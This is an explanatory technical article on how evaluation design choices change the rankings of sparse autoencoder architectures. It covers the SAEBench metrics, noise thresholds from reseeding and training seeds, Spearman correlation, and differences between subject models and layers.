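# How evaluation design choices change the rankings of sparse autoencoders

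## What sparse autoencoder benchmarks measure and how they rank

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that expresses the internal state of another network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, train SAEs to find out which concepts a model represents while it processes text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning. Benchmark suites now rank the many competing SAE designs. The rankings depend partly on the SAEs and partly on decisions by the person running the benchmark.

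A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. Individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model whose activations have n entries stores far more than n concepts, each as a direction in n-dimensional space. The concepts rarely interfere with each other because only a few are active on any one input. If that is right, each activation should be a sum of a few of these directions, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to learn.

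The standard SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation x into a longer vector h, and a decoder, which turns h back into an approximation of x:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each entry of h is one latent. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either off or active with some positive strength. When it is active, the decoder adds that latent's own direction, a column of $W_D$, to the reconstruction in proportion to the strength. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to make this loss as small as possible:

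$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A trained SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the activation has 2,304 entries, while an SAE for it may have 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80.

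Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so researchers can't grade an SAE by comparing its latents with those features. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training SAEs on models of chess and Othello, where they could list properties in advance, such as a knight standing on a particular square. Ordinary language has no such list, so researchers measure things that a good SAE ought to do and hope that these proxies track quality.

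The longest-used proxy is reconstruction at a given sparsity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an SAE could do perfectly on this measure without explaining anything. An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent per token by keeping a separate latent for each possible activation.

### Seven architectures

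In this literature, an architecture is an SAE design, including how it enforces sparsity. The equations above describe the ReLU SAE, the baseline. Gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly, because L0 is a count and has no useful gradient, so the loss penalizes the size of the activations instead. This makes the activations too small. Suppose a single latent's correct activation is 1 and λ = 1. If its actual activation is h, the loss is (1 − h)² + h, which is lowest at h = 1/2, half the correct value. This bias is called shrinkage, and several later designs are ways to avoid it.

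The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues splits the encoder into two paths. The first determines which latents are active, the second estimates how strong they are, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first path. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent a learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged. The loss penalizes L0 directly, using an estimated gradient. P-anneal, which Karvonen and colleagues proposed in the board-game paper, keeps the ReLU encoder but changes the penalty during training. The penalty sums the activations, each raised to the power p. As p falls from 1 to 0.2, the sum gets closer to a count of active latents.

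The TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest latents for each token and zeroes the rest, so L0 equals k by construction. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead of to each token. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations, so an easy token can use one latent while a hard one uses more than eighty.

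Matryoshka SAEs address a different failure. Suppose an SAE has a latent for female names and then learns another latent just for "Lily". Two active latents cost more than one, so the general latent tends to stop responding to "Lily", and what looks like a latent for female names has a hole in it. This is feature absorption, and wider SAEs suffer more from it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries of growing size $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$ inside one SAE and add up their reconstruction errors:

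$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{m}\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone (the full loss also has a small extra term). The early latents have to reconstruct the input reasonably well without the later ones, so the general latent has to activate on "Lily" even if a more specialized latent does too. This makes the overall reconstruction slightly worse.

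An evaluator can set L0 directly for TopK, BatchTopK and the Matryoshka SAEs built on BatchTopK. For the other four, L0 is a result of training, so reaching a target means trying several values of the penalty.

### The eight SAEBench metrics

Most of the published evidence on how these designs compare comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight metrics. Chanin (2026) calls it the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit that tests most of the suite. The subject model is the language model whose activations the SAE takes as input.

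Loss recovered measures reconstruction by its consequences. The evaluator replaces the subject model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how well the model still predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. If these were 3, 3.5 and 13, the score would be 0.95. Zeros raise the loss so much that nearly any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2% for their largest SAE on GPT-4, yet with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

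Automated interpretability measures how well a written description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. A language model (GPT-4o mini in SAEBench) reads passages that activate the latent and writes the description. A judge model then reads 14 new passages and uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. The score is the judge's accuracy over 1,000 latents. Ten of the 14 passages are random draws, so a judge that always answered "no" would often get about ten right.

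In k-sparse probing, the evaluator takes a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French, and picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. A simple classifier then tries to detect the concept from those k latents alone. SAEBench averages the accuracy over 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, for k of 1, 2 and 5, and focuses mainly on k = 1. A classifier that uses raw activation entries instead of latents has an accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. A larger version, sae-probes, joined the suite after publication and has 113 tasks and cross-validated classifiers.

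RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. The evaluator copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and asks the subject model about Paris. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan, and it is clean if the model still answers that people there speak French. The score averages success and cleanness. Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method as an upper reference, and it scored 0.87.

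The absorption metric uses spelling to measure the holes described above. For each letter of the alphabet, a classifier on the raw activations finds the direction that encodes "starts with this letter", and k-sparse probing finds the main latents for it. For each test word, the metric computes the share of the SAE's signal along that direction that comes from other latents encoding the letter in place of the main ones. SAEBench reports one minus this share, so higher is better here too.

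Unlearning is the most applied of the eight. The evaluator picks latents that activate often on hazardous biology texts and rarely on ordinary ones, then sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy drops on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, counting only settings that keep accuracy above 99% on unrelated subjects such as history and geography.

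Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) begins with a classifier that the evaluator has biased on purpose, for instance by training it to tell professors from nurses on examples where every professor is male and every nurse female. The evaluator then deletes (sets to zero) the N latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on balanced data:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

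The three accuracies are those of the classifier after the deletion, the biased classifier before it, and a classifier trained directly on the wanted concept. A score of 1 would mean that the deletion made the biased classifier as accurate as the one trained directly on the wanted concept.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) does not require a biased dataset. It trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as five professions, then deletes the N latents that matter most for one class. The score is the drop in that class's classifier accuracy minus the average drop for the other classifiers. If attorney and dentist have separate latents, deleting the attorney latents should hurt only the attorney classifier. For both SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues focus on N = 20, about as many latents as a person could inspect by hand.

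The eight scores are on very different scales. Chanin ran much of the suite on an SAE of width 65k from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. The SAE scored 0.839 on automated interpretability, 0.722 on 1-sparse probing and 0.706 on RAVEL. With 20 latents deleted, it scored 0.263 on SCR and 0.045 on TPP. A difference of 0.05 between two SAEs would be modest on automated interpretability but larger than this SAE's score on TPP, which is one reason people compare rankings rather than raw scores.

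### The panel and its published ranking

A panel is the set of SAEs that a study compares with one another. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained seven architectures at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k latents and six target L0 values (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640), using the same data in the same order. They used two subject models, training on layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 in the much smaller Pythia-160M. The full grid has 252 combinations, and the published count is over 200 SAEs. Because four of the architectures can miss their target L0, the actual values range from 20 to about 1,000, whereas most earlier work stayed between 20 and 200.

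The main result is for the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. For L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), though it reconstructed less faithfully than TopK and BatchTopK. ReLU scored worst on five metrics (loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP).

Some of these wins are more solid than others. The paper reports a large lead of 30 to 40% for the hierarchical Matryoshka design on SCR and absorption. Its win on sparse probing is less solid because all the scores there fall in a narrow band. In the post that accompanies the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (first version 2024, updated 2025) list Matryoshka as best on the other four metrics and only near the best on sparse probing, although their heading still refers to five metrics. They add that its advantages may shrink or disappear at smaller widths.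 The highest 1-sparse probing scores in the 65k group belong to ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, which is outside the L0 range of the headline result.

The same post reports that the metrics often fail to distinguish the five designs in between: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-anneal. The published ranking therefore effectively has three tiers, with Matryoshka at the top, these five in the middle and ReLU at the bottom. The exception is loss recovered at an L0 below 100, for which Karvonen and colleagues gave a full order: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal, ReLU.

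### Rankings, reversals and rank correlation

A ranking is the order of a panel from highest to lowest score under one metric with all its settings fixed. Ranking individual SAEs is simple, but ranking architectures also requires choosing which SAEs to compare, because the SAEBench panel includes up to 18 SAEs of each architecture per subject model.

Changing the evaluation can move all the scores up or down together, or it can change their order. Chanin measured one Gemma Scope SAE at 0.287 on SCR with the full set of tasks, and at 0.208 with only the biography tasks, which make up half the set (ten latents deleted in both cases). If the other SAEs' scores fell by about as much, the drop would make no difference to anyone choosing between them. A rank reversal, which does make a difference, is a change in which of two SAEs scores better, caused by a change in the evaluation and not in the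 SAEs. The SAEBench panel has an example in the middle tier, where p-anneal scores better than Gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered, even though both metrics are applied to the same trained SAEs.

With more than two SAEs it helps to have one number for how well two rankings agree. The usual choice is the Spearman correlation. For n items, take the difference d between each item's two ranks and compute

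$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The result runs from +1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose one metric puts four SAEs in the order A, B, C, D, and compare that with three other orders:

| SAE | Original rank | Top two swapped | Winner drops to last | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
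| Spearman correlation with the original | +1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |

In the swapped column the differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares sum to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The two metrics rank different SAEs first, even though a coefficient of 0.8 suggests strong agreement. Swapping C and D instead would also give 0.8 without changing which SAE ranks first, so the coefficient doesn't distinguish a reversal at the top, where it matters most, from one lower down. In small panels, a high coefficient can also easily arise by chance. Four items have 24 possible orders, and four of those reach 0.8 or more, so a random ranking would do so one time in six.

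Anyone who ranks SAEs has to settle the following, whether or not the write-up mentions it:

1. how large a score difference must be to count, given that a new random seed changes the scores;
2. which subject model to use, and which of its layers;
3. how to compare architectures at equal sparsity when some of them cannot set L0 exactly;
4. how much tuning and training each architecture gets;
5. which concepts to test, and how many latents the classifier may read or the evaluator may delete;
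6. how to normalize the scores, and whether to combine them into one;
7. which metric to go by when the metrics disagree;
8. whether to check the metric itself against synthetic data with known features.

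## How large a score difference must be to count

Suppose one SAE scores 0.74 on 1-sparse probing and another scores 0.72. The first ranks higher, but rerunning the evaluation with a new random seed may reverse the order. Karvonen and colleagues list determinism among their requirements for SAEBench metrics, but concede that some results are noisy because the suite has few labelled concepts. Chanin's May 2026 audit measured the noise.

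The audit has three tests. In one, Chanin scored an unchanged SAE several times to see how much its scores varied. In another, he trained two small panels of SAEs and scored them throughout training to see whether the differences between SAEs could be distinguished from noise. The third compares scores with the true features in synthetic data, which tests what the metrics measure rather than their precision.

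Chanin co-authored SAEBench, so he has little reason to exaggerate its faults. He also helped implement its absorption metric, which the audit omits on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't score general quality. The audit also omits the unlearning metric, which needs chat models. The lack of a noise estimate for absorption matters more for the published ranking, because absorption is one of the two metrics on which Matryoshka has its largest lead.

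### Three sources of variation

Reseed noise is how much one SAE's score varies when only the evaluation's random seed changes. In automated interpretability, for example, the seed determines which 1,000 latents the language model describes. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents in every run on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE, the score's standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002.

Training-seed noise is the variation between SAEs that differ only in the random seed used to train them. The seed sets the initial weights, and different initial weights can lead to different dictionaries.

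Checkpoint variation is how much an SAE's score changes during a single training run. The same SAE scores slightly differently after 270 million training tokens than after 300 million, and the later score is not always higher.

Averaging repeated runs of an evaluation reduces only reseed noise and gives a precise score for one particular SAE. A claim about an architecture must also hold for other SAEs trained with it, so testing it requires several training runs.

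### A threshold for reseed noise

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE, with caching turned off so that the runs were independent. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. The last three columns show the smallest score difference between two SAEs that counts at 95% confidence, depending on how many times the evaluator scores each SAE.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold, 1 run each | 3 runs each | 5 runs each |
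|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Default sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
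| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.031 |

The single-run threshold follows from a standard argument. If each score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. With σ known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, in 95% of comparisons. But σ is not known. There is only an estimate s from five runs, so the normal distribution's 1.96 has to give way to the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is 2.776:

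$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

With one run per SAE and k = 1, a lead of 0.02 is well above the threshold of 0.004 on sae-probes. On default sparse probing, the threshold is 0.035, so the same lead could easily be chance. Both metrics test whether a single latent can detect a concept, but sae-probes averages over far more tasks.

If the evaluator scores each SAE S times and compares the averages, the threshold shrinks:

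$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

For three runs, the threshold is 2.776 × 0.816 × s, or about 2.27s. For five runs, it is 2.306 × 0.632 × s, or about 1.46s. The audit gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which leave out the formula's √2, so anyone using those multipliers will accept some differences that are too small. On default sparse probing, a lead of 0.02 is just below the threshold with three runs per SAE (0.0204 before rounding) and above it with five.

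The TPP rows are the worst in the table. With 20 latents deleted, the setting Karvonen and colleagues focus on, the single-run threshold is larger than the score. A single run per SAE therefore could not show that this SAE does better than one that scores zero.

The RAVEL score averages two components and is much less noisy than either one alone. Its standard deviation is 0.001, compared with 0.019 for the success of the edits and 0.018 for their cleanness. The errors in the two components must almost cancel, which means that a run with more successful edits has less clean ones.

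These thresholds are approximate. With only five runs, the 95% interval for σ goes from about 0.6s to 2.9s. The noise also depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the test on a 16k Gemma Scope SAE, a GPT-2 SAE and a Llama-3.1-8B SAE, and found the same broad pattern, with little noise in sae-probes and a lot in TPP at small N. He says the standard deviation varies between SAEs by up to about a factor of two, but his tables contain larger differences. For SCR with 500 latents deleted, the standard deviation is 0.007 on the Llama SAE and 0.060 on the GPT-2 SAE. For TPP with 20 deleted, it ranges from 0.001 to 0.021. When a conclusion depends on a score difference close to the threshold, it is safer to rerun the evaluation on one's own SAEs and calculate the threshold from those runs.

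The number of comparisons a study makes also matters. Seven architectures form 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, about one pair would still pass a 95% threshold by luck.

Matryoshka's published lead on SCR is safe from reseed noise. At scores near 0.26, a lead of 30% is about 0.08, well over the single-run threshold of 0.031. Smaller published differences are more mixed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, built a TopK SAE for GPT-2 out of latents that recur in many training runs and compared it with a standard one. Chanin's noise figures for a GPT-2 SAE give a rough check:

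- Automated interpretability rose by 0.032, against a threshold of about 0.012.
- 1-sparse probing rose by 0.017, against about 0.024.
- SCR fell by 0.011, against about 0.016.
- TPP fell by 0.017, against about 0.005.

The gain on automated interpretability is probably large enough to count, though Gerasimov and colleagues used a different judge model from Chanin's, and its noise could differ. The changes on sparse probing and SCR could be chance. The TPP loss is large enough to count only because TPP scores had unusually little noise on Chanin's GPT-2 SAE. It would be too small given the noise he measured on either Gemma SAE.

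### Separating the design from the training seed

To measure training-seed noise, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They differ only in how many nested dictionary sizes (one to four) each training step draws at random. Researchers often want to use a benchmark to judge small design changes like this. He trained each variant from three random seeds for 300 million tokens and scored nine checkpoints per run, which gives 108 scores per metric.

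Let $x_{v,r,t}$ be the score of variant v, trained with seed r, at checkpoint t. The analysis computes three variances:

$$V_{\text{variant}} = \mathrm{Var}_v\big(\mathrm{mean}_{r,t}\; x_{v,r,t}\big)$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \mathrm{mean}_v\big(\mathrm{Var}_r(\mathrm{mean}_t\; x_{v,r,t})\big)$$

$$V_{\text{checkpoint}} = \mathrm{mean}_{v,r}\big(\mathrm{Var}_t\; x_{v,r,t}\big)$$

$V_{\text{variant}}$ is the signal. It measures how far apart the variants' scores are after averaging over seeds and checkpoints. $V_{\text{seed}}$ measures the spread between training runs of the same variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ measures how much scores change between checkpoints within a run. Dividing each by the sum of all three gives its share of the total.

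| Metric | Variant share | Checkpoint share | Training-seed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Default sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

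Even if the four variants were identical, noise would make their averages differ slightly, so the variant share is never zero. Chanin simulated 5,000 panels of random noise with the same layout. The variant share exceeded 0.05 in about 21% of them, 0.10 in about 2%, and 0.20 in fewer than 0.1%. He therefore treats a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that the metric distinguishes the variants.

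Seven of the 34 scores Chanin examined pass. Four are basic properties of the SAE: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, and the fraction of latents that ever activate. The other three are sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5, and RAVEL. Another twelve scores have shares between 0.10 and 0.20, which he calls weak evidence, and the remaining fifteen are below 0.10. The shares for reconstruction are, if anything, too low, because reconstruction improves steadily during training and the analysis counts that real improvement as checkpoint variation.

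The simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, but the nine scores from one training run share whatever advantage or handicap the seed produced. Even if the variants were equally good, their three-seed averages would differ, with a variance about a third of the training-seed term. For sae-probes at k = 1, that variance is roughly 0.03 (a third of 0.08), and the observed variant share of 0.27 is about ten times as large. For RAVEL, it is roughly 0.09 (a third of 0.26), and the observed share of 0.25 is about three times as large. A standard F-test for four variants with three seeds each requires a ratio of about 4.1 at 95% confidence, so sae-probes clearly belongs on the list, but RAVEL may not.

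The rankings of the variants support the same conclusion. Chanin computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of seeds. The average was +1.00 for reconstruction error, +0.67 for sae-probes at k = 1, +0.20 for RAVEL and −0.33 for default sparse probing at k = 1. Random rankings of four items often give negative averages, so the −0.33 is not evidence of a real reversal.

Under nine of the audit's 34 scores, each of the three training seeds produced a different best variant. The nine include default sparse probing at k = 1, SCR with ten latents deleted, and TPP with ten or twenty. If the best variant for each seed were chosen at random from the four, all three would differ with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or about 0.38. Chance would then produce about 13 such cases out of 34, more than the nine observed, so Chanin treats the count as an illustration and not as separate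 evidence.

Nine of the 34 scores had the same winner for all three seeds, while chance would produce only about two. Many of the scores are closely related, so they are not 34 independent trials. Still, the metrics as a group contain some signal about these variants, mostly in reconstruction.

The panel has only three seeds, the minimum for this analysis, so the individual shares are imprecise. It also covers one type of design change on one subject model, and 300 million tokens may not have been enough for the SAEs to finish learning. A bigger design change would have a bigger variant share if the noise stayed the same.

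### When the SAEs are very different

The SAEs in Chanin's other panel differ more from one another. The panel has a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at each of k = 50 and k = 100, trained for 1.5 billion tokens on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each metric, he computed a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by dividing the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores by the typical size of the jitter between checkpoints. Before measuring the jitter, he subtracted a smooth curve from each run so that steady improvement wouldn't count as noise. An SNR of 1 means that the SAEs' scores differ from one another about as much as a single SAE's score changes from one checkpoint to the next.

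| Metric | SNR |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 to 16 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Default sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, N = 50 and 100 | 3.0–3.9 |
| RAVEL | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1–1.6 |

Chanin describes picking a winner from one checkpoint at an SNR below about 2 as roughly a coin flip. For a single pair of SAEs that is too pessimistic. If the true scores and the noise both follow normal distributions, one checkpoint puts a random pair in the right order with probability

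$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(\text{SNR})}{\pi}$$

The chance of ordering two SAEs correctly is 98% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.2, about 95% at 6, 84% at 1.8 and 75% at 1. Picking the best of four SAEs is harder than ordering two.

Automated interpretability has low reseed noise but still ranks near the bottom, because these four SAEs get nearly the same score on it. SCR has much more reseed noise but separates the SAEs better, because their scores are further apart. A metric with a small standard deviation is therefore useful for ranking only if the SAEs differ by more than that. A high SNR isn't sufficient either, since a metric that consistently ranks the worse SAE first would also have one. SCR and TPP scores, for instance, fall during training at some settings.

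The SNR also leaves out training-seed noise, because Chanin trained only one SAE for each design in this panel. It therefore probably overstates the reliability of default sparse probing, which has a respectable SNR of 4.2 here, but for which the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance on the Matryoshka variants. Part of the apparent difference between BatchTopK and Matryoshka could come from the four particular training runs rather than the designs.

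### The training seed also changes the latents

The seed affects which features an SAE learns as well as its score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They then paired every latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones), once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

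Only 30% of latents were shared between training runs for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M. When nine of the Pythia SAEs were compared, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as SAEs got wider and rose with longer training. Some of the unshared latents had clear, accurate descriptions, so a single training run misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

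Scores can still stay fairly steady, because the latents that change tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often and mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Deleting them hurt reconstruction much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity.

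This fits the variance shares above. Reconstruction uses the whole dictionary and had a training-seed share of zero, whereas default sparse probing at k = 1 relies on one latent per concept and had a share of 0.71. If a run fails to learn a clean latent for one of the 35 tasks, the average score drops. Such failures probably even out better over the 113 tasks in sae-probes, which would explain its much smaller share.

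Similar scores are poor evidence of similar dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and sparse probing scores were close, but only 29% of the BatchTopK latents and 47% of the ReLU latents matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case with limited compute. Judging by reconstruction, training looked finished, but the decoder directions from different seeds were barely more alike than those of random dictionaries.

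Architectures differ in how much their latents depend on the training seed. At an L0 of about 60, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable across seeds in ReLU SAEs, 62% in JumpReLU and 52% in both TopK and BatchTopK, but the ReLU SAEs had worse reconstruction. A single training run is therefore probably more representative of the ReLU architecture than of TopK, so training each architecture only once makes the comparison slightly uneven.

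The SAEBench panel has roughly one SAE for each combination of architecture, width and target L0, so it can't measure training-seed noise directly. The L0 targets partly make up for that, because each one is a separate training run. Three targets (40, 80 and 160) lie in the range where Matryoshka has its published lead. If all seven architectures were equally good and the runs were independent, the same architecture would come first at all three targets only one time in 49. A lead across the whole range is therefore much harder to attribute to seed noise than a lead at a single L0.

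## The language model and layer evaluated

The SCR task on biographies tests whether an SAE has separate latents for gender and profession. If the subject model barely represents professions, no SAE trained on its activations can isolate them, so every architecture scores badly. Sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and unlearning all depend on the subject model representing the tested concepts well. Loss recovered and automated interpretability don't, because they use no labelled concepts.

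Some of these metrics partly guard against this by filtering their test items. The absorption metric skips words whose first letter the full classifier gets wrong. RAVEL keeps only the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, and unlearning counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in every ordering of the options. These filters stop an SAE from losing points for the model's errors, but they give each model a slightly different test. They can also leave too little to test. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets.

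### Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B

The SAEBench panel has the same seven architectures on both models, so we can compare their rankings directly. The reconstruction trends agree, but Karvonen and colleagues report substantially different patterns for SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption. The order of the architectures changes on SCR, one of the two metrics where Matryoshka has its largest lead, because that lead does not appear in Pythia-160M.

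Their explanation is that small models have weaker representations of spelling, professions and demographics. They therefore base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, which they consider closer to real-world use. The original Matryoshka paper, by Bussmann and colleagues, adds little evidence about other models. It uses synthetic data and a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories to show how the method works, but it also runs its benchmarks on Gemma-2-2B.

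The explanation fits the pattern, since the rankings agree on the measure that needs no concepts and diverge on those that do. But some other differences between the two models could also matter.

Noise probably doesn't explain why the lead is missing. On Chanin's SAE for GPT-2 small, a model about the same size as Pythia-160M, the SCR score was 0.181 and the single-run threshold was about 0.016. A 30% lead at that level would be 0.054, more than three times the threshold. Noise from training seeds could be larger, but it would have to hide the lead in several separately trained SAEs.

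Training data doesn't explain much either. All the SAEs were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Pythia was also trained on the Pile and Gemma was not, so the SAE training text suits Pythia better, but it's hard to see why that would hurt Matryoshka in particular.

SAE width relative to activation size doesn't explain the difference in Matryoshka's lead between Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B either. A 65k SAE has 85 latents for each of the 768 entries in a Pythia activation, compared with 28 per entry in Gemma. Matryoshka's advantage on Gemma grows with width, so if relative width explained the difference, Matryoshka's lead should be larger on Pythia.

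The comparison between Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B varies relative layer depth as well as model ability. Layer 8 is about two thirds of the way through Pythia-160M, while layer 12 is slightly before the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Testing Pythia-160M at layer 6 would help to separate the effects of depth and ability.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) provides some independent evidence that SCR is sensitive to damage to the subject model. It reports SAEBench scores for Gemma-2-2B before and after pruning, which sets a share of the model's weights to zero. At one early layer, setting the smallest half of the weights to zero cut SCR, measured with ten latents deleted, from 0.239 to 0.086, while loss recovered fell only from 0.990 to 0.954. Pruning also shifts the activations away from those the SAE learned to reconstruct, so weaker concepts may not explain the whole drop. A lower score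 for one SAE also doesn't show that Matryoshka would lose its lead.

Matryoshka's SCR advantage holds at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B but not at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Model ability is the most plausible explanation for the difference, but nobody has separated its effect from that of layer depth, so it is safest to limit the conclusion to these two settings.

### Different layers of the same model

Karvonen and colleagues compared layers by scoring Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. These layers are roughly 20%, 47% and 74% of the way through each model.

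Sparse probing scores rise at later layers in both models. This rise alone would mislead only someone comparing SAEs from different layers, such as layer 5 and layer 19.

Unlearning scores drop to near zero at the last layer tested in each model, whatever the SAE's width, so they can't rank SAEs meaningfully there. The scores are probably this low because an edit so late in the model comes after most of the relevant processing. An earlier version of the absorption metric had a similar problem. It checked whether deleting a latent affected the model's spelling, but the effect always vanished in later layers, after the model had moved the information to the final token. SAEBench's version drops that check, so it works at any layer.

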